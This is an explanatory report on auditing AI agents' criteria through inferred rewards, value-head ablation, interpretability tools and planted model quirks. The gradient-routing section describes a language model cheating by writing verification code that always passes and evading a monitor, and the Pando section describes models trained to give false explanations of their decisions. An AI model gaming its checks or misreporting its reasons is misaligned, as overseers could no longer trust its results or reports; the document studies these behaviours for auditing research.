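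All three groups then trained the original model on the inferred reward to see whether it would behave like the audited one. For the smaller of the two models tested by Joselowitz and colleagues, the probability of toxic output fell from 12.4 per cent to 6.2 per cent under the inferred reward and 6.7 per cent under the true one. The models retrained by Beigi and colleagues won between 45.8 and 49.2 per cent of comparisons with the audited models, as judged by GPT-4, where 50 per cent would be an even split. Bou and colleagues inferred the reward in five rounds, adding data each time. Training on the first round's reward produced fragments such as "Edit. And", but the rewards from later rounds led to coherent text and reduced toxicity about as much as the true reward did.

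These results support using the methods to reconstruct an overall training reward. They don't test whether the methods can tell how many criteria make up that reward, because each inferred reward gives a response a single number. If the chatbot's inferred reward scored its drafts 12, 10 and 7, each score could be a total for accuracy, brevity and courtesy or a rating on a single standard.

A good fit is no evidence that the model has only one criterion either. In the theory behind the method used by Beigi and colleagues, a response's reward is

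R = log(probability after training / probability before training) + a constant for the prompt

If training makes a response three times as likely, its reward rises by log 3, or about 1.1, whatever caused the change. This kind of reward exists both for a model that has learned one standard and for one that switches at random among several.

One of the five known rewards came from ArmoRM, a reward model that combines several objectives. The method returned a single score for it too, and its rank correlation, 0.81, was the lowest of the five. The gap is small and could have other causes, so it isn't good evidence that the reward combined several objectives.

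Bou and colleagues also infer a range of rewards, but this range shows how uncertain the auditor is about the weights in one reward, not several criteria. It can narrow with more data even if the model has several criteria. They leave audits of models with multiple objectives to future work.

Beigi and colleagues do split their inferred reward into parts, using a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks another network's activity into simpler features. For a model rewarded for long answers, they found 22 features linked to exploiting the reward and grouped them into four families, including needless caveats and repetition. The features detected exploitative responses well, but they came from the network Beigi and colleagues trained to imitate the reward, not from the language model under audit. The number of features also depends on settings such as how many the autoencoder may use, so neither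 22 nor four is a count of the language model's criteria.

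## Reinforcement learners with a separate value head for each reward

Some reinforcement learners have a separate output, called a head, for each reward. Each head estimates how much of its reward an action will eventually earn. A researcher can switch off one head and see how the agent's choices change. This was not possible in the audits of language models, which returned only one score for each response.

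### One estimate for each reward

*Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Russell and Zimdars, 2003) builds an agent from subagents that each have their own reward. Each subagent gives every action a Q-value, its estimate of the total future reward if the agent takes that action. A central arbitrator adds up the Q-values and picks the action with the highest total. *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning* (Van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017) does the same with a single neural network whose heads share their lower layers. Adding is still common. For example, *Automated Hybrid Reward Scheduling via Large Language Models for Robotic Skill Learning* (2025) gives each reward its own value estimate and sums the resulting policy updates.

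The designer decides how many heads there are. In one experiment by van Seijen and colleagues, an agent collected fruit on a 10 by 10 grid and earned 1 point for each piece. They split this reward into ten, one for each place where fruit could appear, and gave each its own head. The ten heads can rank moves differently, but they all predict reward from fruit, so it's debatable whether a test should report one criterion or ten. Rewards that differ in kind, such as accuracy, brevity and courtesy, give the test a clear right answer.

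They also need to check that each head measures what its label suggests. After every step, the agent moves head k's estimate for the action it has just taken towards

r_k + γ Q_k(s′, a′)

Here r_k is the reward it received, γ is the discount factor, s′ is the new situation and a′ is an assumed next action. Three training methods differ only in how they choose a′:

- **Hybrid Reward Architecture:** the action that head k alone rates highest.
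- **Sarsa:** the action the agent actually takes next.
- **Decomposed reward Q-learning:** the action with the highest total across all heads.

Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, compared the three algorithms in a small grid world with gold, treasure, a monster and cliffs, where they could calculate the correct values exactly. With Sarsa and decomposed reward Q-learning, the heads' estimates came very close to those values. With the Hybrid Reward Architecture, the estimates stayed far off, and when the agent reached the cell below the treasure, it pushed against a wall until time ran out. Taking the treasure would have ended the episode, so the gold head gave a higher estimate to pushing against the wall, after which the agent could still fetch the gold. The treasure head's estimate was about the same for both actions. The total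 was therefore higher for pushing against the wall at every step, and the agent collected neither the gold nor the treasure.

A value head with wrong estimates still influences the agent's choices, but it may rank the options differently than its reward would. Researchers should therefore determine the correct answer for a test from the heads' outputs rather than from the list of rewards.

The Hybrid Reward Architecture does have one advantage for ablation. Each of its heads learns independently of the others, so removing one doesn't make the rest less accurate. The other two methods train every head to predict the rewards the whole agent will receive, and those predictions become inaccurate once a removal changes the agent's behaviour. Researchers can avoid the problem by testing choices that end the episode at once, because all three methods learn the same values when there is no next action.

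### Replacing the sum with a vote

An agent that adds its heads' values gives each option a single score, so its preferences won't cycle. To build an agent whose preferences do cycle, researchers can rank the heads and ignore small differences, as in the delivery robot, or apply a voting rule to them. *Unifying Ensemble Methods for Q-learning via Social Choice Theory* (2019) treats heads as voters and shows that several existing ways of combining them match known voting rules.

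*Off-Policy Reward Shaping with Ensembles* (2015) gives formulas for two such rules. In majority voting, each head gives one vote to the action it rates highest. In rank voting, each head scores the n actions by rank, from n − 1 for the highest to 0 for the lowest. The action with the highest total wins, with ties broken at random. Only the order of a head's estimates matters, so a head with large rewards can't dominate the others. Adding the estimates, by contrast, works badly when modules have incomparable reward scales, according to *Composable Modular Reinforcement Learning*.

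With two options, both rules amount to a majority vote, so three heads with suitable rankings will produce a cycle, as the ensemble of reward models did. But the heads have to vote again on each pair. If they ranked all three drafts once and the agent kept the points as a fixed score for each draft, every draft would have 2 + 1 + 0 = 3 points, and the agent would choose between any two by coin toss.

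### Removing one head at a time

Suppose an agent has three value heads that rank drafts A, B and C. The accuracy head ranks them A > B > C, the brevity head B > C > A, and the courtesy head C > A > B. The agent follows the majority and tosses a coin when the heads are tied. The table shows how often it makes each choice in the cycle.

| Head removed | A over B | B over C | C over A |
|---|---|---|---|
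| None | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Brevity | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Courtesy | 50% | 100% | 50% |

Removing any head breaks the cycle, so the break alone is little help in working out what that head did. The preference that survives is more useful. Without the accuracy head, the agent still always takes C over A, because only the accuracy head ranked A above C. Similarly, a surviving preference for A over B indicates that the brevity head was removed, and one for B over C indicates the courtesy head.

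If removing a head turns a majority for A over B into a tie, that head must have voted for A. Removing the accuracy head creates ties between A and B and between B and C, so that head must have ranked A above B and B above C. A tester who knows that the agent takes a majority vote can therefore work out each head's full ranking from choices alone. The tester would need new drafts to find out whether a head responds to accuracy or to something else that ranks these drafts the same way.

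The tester also has to be careful when judging whether removing a head has ended a cycle. Each removal leaves two tied pairs and one certain preference, as with the delivery robot that cared only about safety, so the majority choices can still form a cycle by chance. If the program settled ties in favour of the draft listed first, it would still choose A over B, B over C and C over A every time with the accuracy head removed.

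Ablation can reveal criteria even in an agent that adds the values from its heads, where a cycle test detects nothing. With the points from the chatbot's original table, the three drafts total 12, 10 and 7. Removing the accuracy head changes the totals to 3, 4 and 5, which reverses the ranking. Removing the brevity head gives 11, 7 and 5, and removing the courtesy head gives 10, 9 and 4, neither of which changes the ranking. A tester who saw only choices among these drafts would detect only one of the three criteria.

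Reading the heads' numbers directly reveals all three, but interpreting them requires knowing how the agent combines them. Juozapaitis and colleagues explain a choice by the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages. Draft A leads B by 3 points on accuracy and 1 on courtesy, and trails by 2 on brevity, so their explanation for choosing A would be accuracy alone. That is correct for the agent that adds but incomplete for the agent that votes, because A and B would tie without the courtesy head.

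### Controls for an ablation test

Damaging almost any part of a network might disrupt a preference cycle, so the obvious control is to remove a random part of the same size as the value head. If that breaks the cycle just as often, the result from removing the head is weak evidence that the head in particular contributes to the cycle.

A more sensitive control is to weaken the accuracy head gradually. The researcher has to do this by reducing the weight of the head's vote, because the vote depends only on the order of its estimates and shrinking them would have no effect. In a noiseless agent, reducing the weight would change nothing until it reached zero. But if the agent makes each choice with a probability given by the logistic function of the vote margin, reducing the weight has a distinctive effect.

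| Weight of accuracy vote | A over B | B over C | C over A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 88% | 50% |
| 1 | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 62% | 82% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 88% |

As the weight of the accuracy vote falls, two preferences weaken and the third strengthens. Damage that weakened all the heads equally would instead push all three preferences towards 50 per cent.

Duplicate heads can skew the test in either direction. Suppose each of the three heads has an exact copy, so that every preference in the cycle wins by 4 votes to 2. Removing one accuracy head leaves majorities of 3–2, 3–2 and 4–1. The cycle survives, and a tester might conclude that accuracy doesn't matter. But in an agent with two accuracy heads, two brevity heads and one courtesy head, removing one accuracy head leaves A and B tied, which breaks the cycle even though all three criteria are still present. Removing heads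 in pairs as well as one at a time would expose the copies.

The most demanding control is to remove heads one at a time from an agent with only one reward. Suppose all three of its heads learned to estimate accuracy. As with the ensemble of accuracy models, their small errors could lead them to rank almost equally accurate drafts A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Removing each head in turn would then give the same results as in the ablation table, and the tester would wrongly report three criteria. Testing drafts that differ widely in accuracy would reveal the mistake, because the three heads would agree on them and removing any one would change nothing.

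No published study appears to have run a cycle test on an agent with several value heads and scored the result against those heads. Huang and colleagues come closest. They built cycles from a data set that rates four responses to each prompt on qualities such as helpfulness and honesty. They picked three responses that each beat another on a different quality, then added a fourth that was better than all three. When they trained preference models on these comparisons, accuracy rose from 50 to 75 per cent as the models learned that the fourth response always wins, then to 100 per cent as they learned the cycle. A model limited to one plane failed to capture the cycle. A suitable model can therefore learn a cycle from labelled comparisons, but these models had no separate heads to remove, and the experiment scored their accuracy without testing any estimate of how many qualities produced the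 cycle.

### A maze network trained on one reward

Most trained networks have no labelled heads, so researchers have to look for the parts that influence behaviour. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied a network with 3.5 million parameters that another group had trained to find cheese in a maze. Its only reward was 10 points for reaching the cheese, which during training was always in the 5-by-5 block of squares at the top right. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the top-right corner.

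Whether the network went to the cheese or the corner was partly predictable. Mini and colleagues studied about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the two separated. A regression on three distances correctly predicted whether the network would reach the cheese in 82.4 per cent of cases, compared with 71.4 per cent for always guessing that it would. The network was more likely to go to the cheese when the straight-line distance to it was short, even after controlling for the number of steps needed to get there. They conclude that the network pursued different goals in different contexts, much as shard theory would predict.

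They then looked at a layer about halfway through the network, which has 128 channels, each a grid of activations. They identified by eye 11 channels whose activity followed the cheese's position. They replaced the activity in those channels with activity recorded in another maze, and checked the network's most likely move at the point where the two routes separated. Over 200 mazes, this move changed 40 per cent of the time when the cheese in the other maze was in a different place, and 11 per cent when it was in the same place.

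They also replaced 11 channels chosen at random. The table gives the average change in the network's move probabilities over all open squares in 30 mazes.

| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| 11 that track the cheese | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 chosen at random | 0.60% | 0.54% |

The position of the cheese mattered only for the channels that track it, which supports the idea that they carry this information. But replacing these channels had a larger effect than replacing random ones even when the cheese was in the same place. The channels may also carry other information, or, as Mini and colleagues note, they may have picked unusually influential channels by chance.

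They could also redirect the network by raising a single activation in one channel at the target position. In one size of maze, this gave an average of 0.647 on a scale from 0 to 1 that measures how readily the network follows the direct path to a square. Raising activations in all 11 channels gave 0.695. Moving the cheese itself worked better than either, so other parts of the network must also track the cheese.

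Mini and colleagues also tried to turn each goal up or down. They recorded the network's activations with and without the cheese and took the difference. Subtracting that difference made the network much less likely to go for the cheese, but adding it had no effect. Adding a similar vector for the corner attracted the network to the corner, while subtracting it had no effect. The two effective changes did not interfere with each other when applied together, which is some evidence that the tendencies are separable.

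These interventions may have changed the network's information about the cheese's location more than its goal of reaching the cheese. Subtracting the cheese vector often had the same effect as hiding the cheese, and a channel that records the cheese's location need not affect how strongly the network pursues it. To test which one an intervention changes, researchers could train a network both to report the cheese's location and to decide whether to fetch it. Removing the location information should impair both abilities, but the reports should stay accurate if only the goal is removed.

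So one reward led to two tendencies. Researchers partly located the circuits for cheese but identified no specific channels for the corner. A tester who treated the number of rewards as the correct count would mark a result of two as a false alarm, even though two describes the network's behaviour better.

### Training behaviours into chosen parts

Researchers can decide in advance where a network will learn each behaviour, instead of searching for the relevant parts afterwards. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) do this with a mask that stops each training example from updating anything outside a chosen part of the network. The whole network still helps to produce the output.

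They first tried routing on networks that compress pictures of handwritten digits and then reconstruct them. Ordinary training gave little separation, since a network trained only on the digits 0 to 4 could also reconstruct 5 to 9 fairly accurately. They used routing to assign each group of digits to its own half of the compressed code. A separate decoder given only the half for 5 to 9 could reconstruct those digits, but produced almost the same picture for every digit from 0 to 4. This is good evidence that the information was separate, and it doesn't depend on removing anything.

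Cloud and colleagues then trained an agent to reach two kinds of square, diamonds and ghosts, on a 5 by 5 grid. The agent had one module for each kind and a gate that blended their outputs. In episodes where the training program could identify which kind of square the agent had reached, it updated only the matching module and trained the gate to use it. After training, switching off the ghost module made the agent go to the diamonds. This worked to some extent even when the program could identify 1 per cent of the squares. At 5 per cent, the agent did about as well as agents trained by other methods with six times as much information.

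An agent like this would suit a cycle test if it had at least three kinds of square and a module for each. Cycles are possible because the gate takes the whole grid as input, so it can change the weights in its average according to which squares are on offer. If the weights were fixed, averaging would rule out cycles.

The method also works in much larger networks, and one recent experiment included the equal-size control. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, on arithmetic puzzles. The model wrote both a solution and the program that checked it, so it could cheat by writing a check that always passed. A monitor caught this trick but missed others. Ward and colleagues added two small sets of neurons, called adapters, to the model. Attempts the monitor flagged changed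 only one adapter, while all other attempts changed both.

The trained model used the trick in up to 38 per cent of its attempts. When Ward and colleagues removed the adapter meant for cheating, cheating of every kind fell almost to zero. When they trained the same two adapters without routing and removed one, the model still cheated about 22 per cent of the time. The drop in cheating therefore depended on where the behaviour was located, not just on how many neurons were removed.

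The separation came from the monitor. The reward was a single number that was the same for honest and dishonest solutions, and it did not require the model to keep them apart. The separation may also be imperfect. Honest attempts changed both adapters, so removing one can also remove useful skills, and Ward and colleagues report that routing often reduces performance on the intended task.

A routed part may also contain more than its label suggests. Cloud and colleagues argue that once a part has learned features from labelled examples, it also handles similar unlabelled examples, so the rest of the network is less likely to learn those features. They call this absorption. Ward and colleagues found only weak evidence for it in their experiments. If it does happen, one part could hold two related criteria, and a tester who counted criteria by removing parts would count too few.

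### Agents trained on two goals in turn

*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) studies what happens when an agent learns one goal after another. Brown and Young trained agents to reach an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze, such as a red cross, and then trained many of them on a different object. Afterwards, they put each of 298 agents in mazes with two objects, covering all 276 pairs of 24 objects, and recorded which object it reached first in 100 attempts per pair.

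One score per object described these choices well. Brown and Young fitted Bradley–Terry scores to three-quarters of each agent's pairs. Excluding near ties, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent preferred in 89.7 per cent of the other pairs. Features of the first goal kept some of their value after the second stage of training, even when the second goal didn't include them, so the agents had not simply switched to their latest goal.

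Brown and Young explain this with a model in which an object's value is the sum of the values of its features. Training raises the values of the goal's features until the goal reaches a fixed target value. Suppose the target is 1 and all features start at 0 with the same learning rate. Training on a red cross gives 0.5 to red and 0.5 to the cross shape. A red ring is then worth 0.5, so training on it adds only 0.25 to red and 0.25 to the ring shape. The agent ends up valuing crosses at 0.5 and rings at 0.25, although it trained on the ring last. In the full model, some features have higher learning rates than others, and training on one feature can change the value of another. The full model predicted the direction of 87.7 per cent of the agents' preferences from their training histories. A version that ignored the order of training did almost as well, at 87.1 per cent.

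If this model is right, an agent trained on two goals ends up with one total for each object. A cycle test would then indicate a single criterion, even though features of both goals affect the agent's choices. Brown and Young examined only behaviour, so nobody knows whether the two goals occupy different parts of the network.

They didn't count cycles either. Some of the roughly 10 per cent of preferences that the scores got wrong could be part of cycles, but chance could also explain many of them. With 100 attempts, an agent that has no preference between two objects will often reach one of them 56 times and the other 44, a large enough gap to count as a preference in their test. Their data contain 2,024 triples of objects for each agent. Researchers could compare the number of cyclic triples with the number in choices simulated from the fitted scores, and then check whether agents trained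 on two goals have more cyclic triples than agents trained on one.

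## Language models with planted decision rules

Finding the factors behind a language model's decisions is harder than switching off labelled value heads. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) tested whether tools that examine a model's internals help find these factors. They trained 720 small language models to follow known rules, then compared several tools with reading the models' answers alone. Gradient-based tools helped a little with predicting decisions and more with identifying the right factors, while the others gave no reliable benefit.

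### Building models with known rules

Each model answers one kind of yes-or-no question: whether to buy a car, whether to watch a film, or whether a request violates a policy. In the car setting, the model reads a sentence describing a car by ten fields. Five have two possible values each (brand, colour, drivetrain, interior and condition), and five are numbers (year, horsepower, miles per gallon, seats and price).

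For each model, Zhong and colleagues drew a random decision tree that uses between one and four of the fields. The tree checks one field at a time until it reaches a yes or a no. A two-field tree might recommend used cars below $50,000 and new cars above that price. Price and condition together determine every answer, but neither predicts it alone, because the model recommends about half of the used cars and half of the new ones. A regression like the one used by Plunkett and colleagues would give both fields weights near zero.

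Zhong and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B, a Google model with about 2 billion parameters, on 100,000 examples of each tree's decisions. They worded the examples in about 1,000 ways and kept only models that followed their tree more than 95 per cent of the time in a format absent from training. They also varied what the models learned to say about themselves:

- With truthful explanations, each training answer came with the real reason for it.
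- With no explanations, the training answers were a bare yes or no.
- With false explanations, each answer was correct, but the reason came from a decoy tree that used none of the same fields.

Each combination of setting, number of fields and type of explanation had 20 models. The explanations matter because a tool can seem to uncover a hidden rule that asking the model would also have revealed.

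### Predicting ninety answers from ten

Zhong and colleagues tested each model on 100 new items, half with the answer yes and half with no, so guessing would be right half the time. Every method received the same ten items with the model's answers, plus at most one other source of information. GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model, wrote a rule that seemed to fit, and the older GPT-4.1 applied that rule to the other 90 items.

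One extra source was the model's own explanation. Zhong and colleagues started its reply with its answer and the word "because", then recorded what it wrote next. The others were outputs from tools that look inside the network:

- Gradients measure how much a tiny change in the network's representation of each input word would push the answer towards yes or no.
- Relevance patching passes the output back through the network layer by layer, dividing it among the parts that contributed. It treats some of the network's more complicated steps as constants, which makes the result less noisy than ordinary gradients.
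- The logit lens takes the network's activity at an intermediate layer and converts it into words as if that layer were the last.
- Sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activity into simpler features, came with a written description of each feature, such as "car brands and models".
- Circuit tracing, introduced in *Circuit Tracing*, substitutes more interpretable components for parts of the network and draws a graph of the steps that lead to the output.

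Earlier work gave some reason to expect relevance patching to beat gradients. In *RelP*, Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) compared both methods against the results of replacing a network's activity with activity from another input, as Mini and colleagues did in the maze network. For one type of layer in GPT-2 Large, the correlation with those results was 0.956 for relevance patching and 0.006 for the gradient method.

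### What the tools added

The table gives the percentage of held-out answers predicted correctly, followed by an F1 score for naming the right fields. F1 combines precision (the share of named fields that the tree uses) with recall (the share of the tree's fields that the method named). A method that named two of a tree's three fields and no others would score 80 out of 100.

| Added to the ten answers | No explanations | Truthful explanations | False explanations |
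|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0 / 61.6 | 73.0 / 60.1 | 75.0 / 64.2 |
| Model's own explanation | 76.4 / 65.7 | 81.8 / 80.5 | 73.1 / 56.2 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 / 78.4 | 79.4 / 75.7 | 78.7 / 75.6 |
| Gradients | 77.9 / 73.6 | 75.8 / 71.4 | 77.6 / 73.7 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 / 62.1 | 72.8 / 60.4 | 75.5 / 65.1 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9 / 63.2 | 72.0 / 58.2 | 74.9 / 64.7 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 / 60.2 | 70.7 / 57.0 | 75.5 / 65.6 |

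When the models explained themselves truthfully, asking them worked as well as any internal tool. When they gave false explanations, asking was worse than using the ten answers alone. In that case, GPT-5.1's rules mentioned decoy fields 21.8 per cent of the time, compared with 15.2 per cent expected by chance. Asking helped slightly even when the models had learned no explanations. One of *Pando*'s authors notes in a blog post that these models sometimes revealed relevant information.

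Without truthful explanations, the two gradient-based tools raised accuracy by about 3 to 5 percentage points. They helped much more with naming fields, where relevance patching added 16.8 points for models with no explanations. The gains differ because a rule needs thresholds as well as fields. A four-field tree has 15 branching points, so GPT-5.1 could identify all four fields and still get many of the thresholds wrong. With four fields, every method that used GPT-5.1 was right only 57 to 61 per cent of the time.

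The gain in accuracy also depends on how good the behavioural baseline is. Zhong and colleagues tried a simple program that draws 200,000 random trees, discards those that conflict with the ten answers and takes a vote among the rest. Without using the model's internals, it scored 77.1 per cent with no explanations and 78.5 per cent with false ones. With false explanations, it beat ordinary gradients and came within 0.2 points of relevance patching. The program was written with the knowledge that the rule was a tree, which testers of a real model would lack. But its success suggests that GPT-5.1 did not use all the information in the answers. The case for examining the model's internals is stronger for naming fields, where the program scored 68.0 per cent with no explanations, about 10 points below relevance patching.

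Internal tools helped most when there were few labelled answers. With three answers instead of ten, relevance patching did about 10 points better than using the answers alone, and the gap narrowed as the number of answers grew.

Zhong and colleagues also ran Claude Code, an AI coding agent, for about 25 hours to try to improve the method. The best of its 78 versions scored 82.7 per cent on the car models, compared with 80.7 for relevance patching, and gained about a point on the other tests. Some of its early comparisons were unreliable because the same code could score 83.5 per cent on one run and 77.3 on the next.

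### Better names but the same count

The field score reflects both whether GPT-5.1 named the right number of fields and whether it named the right ones. The published precision and recall can separate the two, because together they imply roughly how many fields GPT-5.1 named. The next table shows this separation for models with no explanations.

| Fields in the tree | Named from answers alone (correct) | Named with relevance patching (correct) |
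|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 (1.0) | 1.0 (1.0) |
| 2 | 1.9 (1.5) | 1.9 (1.8) |
| 3 | 2.1 (1.2) | 2.1 (1.8) |
| 4 | 2.2 (1.1) | 2.3 (1.8) |

Relevance patching made the fields GPT-5.1 named more likely to be right, but barely changed the number of fields, which levelled off at about two with or without the tool. The instructions to give a concise rule and use Occam's razor probably contributed to this. In many cases, ten answers are also too few to show that a fourth field is needed.

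The scores from relevance patching don't make it obvious how many fields a model uses either. In one example, a model that used only miles per gallon had average scores of 20.7 for that field, 9.8 for horsepower and 7.0 for year. A model that used drivetrain, horsepower and colour had scores of 14.2, 12.4 and 7.7 for those fields, and 6.3 for year. Any fixed cut-off low enough to include colour in the second model would also include horsepower in the first. Counting the fields that score at least half as much as the top one gives the right answer for both models, but only narrowly, because horsepower scores 47 per cent of the top score in the first and colour scores 54 per cent in the second. A tester could try that rule on all 720 models before trusting it.

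A single run can also be misleading. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) retrained 80 of the car models and ran the relevance-patching method five times on one whose tree used miles per gallon, interior and horsepower. The resulting rules named two, three, three, one and two fields. Both three-field rules included at least one wrong field, and they predicted 87 and 47 per cent of the answers. For a model whose tree used only one field, all five runs found the correct rule.

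### Which field is present and which field decides

To find out why most tools failed, Zhong and colleagues turned each tool's output into a score for every two-valued field in the car setting. They measured how much of the variation in these scores depended on the field, its value, and whether the model's tree used that field. Each column below gives the variation explained beyond the columns to its left.

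| Tool | Which field | Its value | Whether the tree uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance patching | 3.4% | 1.9% | 55.5% |
| Gradients | 5.3% | 2.0% | 19.0% |
| Logit lens | 46.8% | 0.2% | 2.3% |
| Sparse autoencoder, favouring rare features | 32.9% | 1.8% | 0.2% |
| Sparse autoencoder, features ranked by gradient | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

Sparse autoencoders and the logit lens mostly detect what a network represents, including information that doesn't affect its answer. A sparse autoencoder's feature for BMW cars becomes active whenever the sentence mentions a BMW, whether or not brand affects the model's answer. The logit lens likewise gives some field names high scores in every model. Gradients measure how the answer would respond to a change in the input, so fields that the decision tree doesn't use tend to get low scores.

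Zhong and colleagues checked this by comparing models that used a given field with models that didn't. Averaged over all ten fields, relevance patching gave the field a higher score in the model that used it about 90 per cent of the time, and gradients did so 85 per cent of the time. The logit lens and sparse autoencoders did so 50 or 51 per cent of the time, which is no better than chance.

The failures may partly reflect how Zhong and colleagues set up the tools. They took the autoencoders from the original Gemma model and did not retrain them on the fine-tuned versions. The post about *Pando* cites the cost of retraining and a worry that using relevant data would leak extra answers. The setup favoured the gradient tools, because each field corresponds to particular words in the input, and adding up the scores for those words gives a score for the field. This would not work for a standard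 such as courtesy, which does not correspond to particular words.

### How much an internal tool can add

Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on what any internal tool can contribute. Let D be the labelled answers, V the model's explanation, W the tool's output, X a new item and Y the model's answer to it. The best accuracy possible with the tool exceeds the best possible without it by at most

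√(I(Y; W | D, V, X) / 2)

where I is the amount of information W provides about Y beyond what D, V and X already provide. The proof has three steps:

1. The best predictor always picks the likelier answer. If it gives yes a probability p, it is right with probability 1/2 + |p − 1/2|.
2. If the tool's output changes that probability to q, the chance of being right rises by at most |q − p|.
3. A standard result called Pinsker's inequality limits |q − p| to the square root of half the divergence between the two predictions. The average of that divergence is I, and the average of the square roots can't exceed the square root of the average.

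Adding 5 percentage points requires at least 2 × 0.05² = 0.005 units of information, on a scale where the result of a fair coin toss is worth 0.69. This is so little that the bound rarely rules out a useful tool. The bound matters most when I is zero, as when a truthful explanation states the whole rule. Nothing about Y then remains unknown, so no tool can improve on the best use of that explanation. A tool could still help an imperfect predictor such as GPT-5.1 by pointing out something the predictor had overlooked.

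In the proof, Y can be the answer to any yes-or-no question, such as whether an agent has more than one criterion. An internal tool may add much more to answering that question than to predicting decisions. For example, a tester could correctly predict every choice made by the voting ensemble that has two extra accuracy models and still report one criterion instead of three. An internal tool couldn't improve those predictions, but it could correct the count.

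### Controls for a cycle test

Anyone who claims that an intervention reveals an agent's criteria should compare it with a behavioural method given the same data. The post about *Pando* criticises an earlier benchmark, AuditBench, for giving its behavioural auditor a large budget while supplying sparse-autoencoder results for only 50 fixed prompts. Ablation can instead give the internal method more data. Switching off each of three value heads in turn produces three new sets of choices, so the behavioural method should get as many additional choices, preferably between options the tester selects.

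Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, dealt with this problem by excluding interventions. They asked an AI predictor whether a proposed edit to a prompt would change a language model's behaviour. Because steering the model or replacing its activity could come close to running the experiment that the predictor was supposed to forecast, they allowed only tools that read the model's activity. None of the three they tried, including sparse autoencoders, led to better predictions than reading the conversation alone. The behaviour they studied had arisen naturally rather than being planted.

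Researchers should also test cycle methods on agents that misdescribe themselves. Plunkett and colleagues found that models could report their planted weights with some accuracy, so a method that relies on a model's self-report might do well on honest agents only because their reports are accurate. Researchers could train versions of the same majority-vote agent to name its three standards, to say nothing about them, or to claim that it judges by a fourth. A method that recovers the standards from the agent's choices or internal workings should return the same three for every version.

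The models built by Zhong and colleagues can't serve as agents for testing preference-cycle methods, because each one judges a single item at a time. How strongly a model answers yes gives each car one score, and choosing between cars by that score would never produce a cycle. The fields also aren't quite criteria, since the tree that recommends cheap used cars and expensive new ones depends on price without favouring either low or high prices. Researchers would have to train some models to compare two cars, for example by a majority vote of price, year and fuel economy, and others to compare them on price alone.

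## How far results on built agents carry over to frontier models

A method can find the right fields in one built model and miss them in another that learned the same rule differently. Frontier models acquire whatever criteria they have through much longer and more varied training, so a result from one built agent is weak evidence about them unless it holds across training methods. No published study appears to have compared cycle-test results across training methods. The closest evidence comes from language models in which researchers planted a single behaviour.

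### One quirk, seven training methods

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, planted three harmless quirks in language models with about a billion parameters: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of bringing up submarines in military conversations. "Model organism" is a common name for a language model built in this way. They used three kinds of training data:

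- **Transcripts:** the model imitates conversations that show the quirk.
- **Documents:** the model learns from invented articles and advertisements that have the quirk woven into them.
- **Preference pairs:** the model learns to favour a response with the quirk over one without it, by a method called direct preference optimisation (DPO).

Using each kind alone and mixed with an equal amount of unrelated data gave six versions. For the seventh, they worked the quirk into the model developers' original preference data, which is closer to how an unwanted habit might arise by accident. With two base models and some extra versions, this came to 61 models. They then trained 96 "students", ordinary models that picked up a quirk by imitating the output of a model that had it.

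A strong quirk is easier to find than a weak one, so Szablewski and colleagues adjusted the training until the versions of each quirk showed it about equally often. Most versions' rates were within 6 percentage points of the seventh's. They then tried several tools, including an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity.

| Models | Quirk identified with the oracle |
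|---|---|
| All directly trained models | 41.1% |
| Quirk worked into the original preference data | 10.8% |
| Students of transcript-trained models | 28.9% |
| Students of document-trained models | 21.7% |
| Students of DPO-trained models | 5.6% |

Testing the oracle on only one of these groups could have made it look fairly good or nearly useless, depending on the group. The ranking of training methods also changed across quirks and tools, and sometimes between the two base models. Shuffling the training examples made little difference, at least for the cake quirk, so randomness in training probably doesn't explain these differences.

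Adding unrelated data, which researchers often recommend to make built models more realistic, had no consistent effect on how hard the quirk was for the oracle to find. Across eight comparisons, the quirk was clearly harder to find in two, clearly easier in two, and about as hard in the other four.

The strongest results came when a tool could compare the quirky model with the original. A tester of a frontier model may have no such original. Developers keep earlier versions, but a criterion that formed gradually could be present in both the earlier and current versions, so comparing them would not reveal it.

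### What retraining the Pando models changed

Fine-tuning can also damage a model. Before retraining 80 of the Pando car models, Wang and colleagues checked how far the released versions had drifted from the original Gemma model. On a test of general chat quality, the released models averaged 85.7 per cent of the original's score. On school mathematics problems, an AI judge could tell their reasoning from the original's about 77 per cent of the time, where 50 per cent would mean no detectable difference.

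Wang and colleagues kept each decision tree but installed it with DPO instead of imitation, again requiring 95 per cent accuracy. Chat quality rose to about 94 per cent of the original's, and the judge's accuracy fell to about 55 per cent.

They then reran nine of the methods from the Pando study and asked whether changes in a model's health predicted changes in each method's success. They did for the logit lens, where four measures of health explained 25 per cent of the variation in improvement, beyond what tree depth explained. The logit lens improved most on the models whose general knowledge and chat quality recovered most. The link was weaker for circuit tracing, and it disappeared when they left out any one of certain models. For relevance patching, better chat quality went with slightly worse results, though this could be chance.

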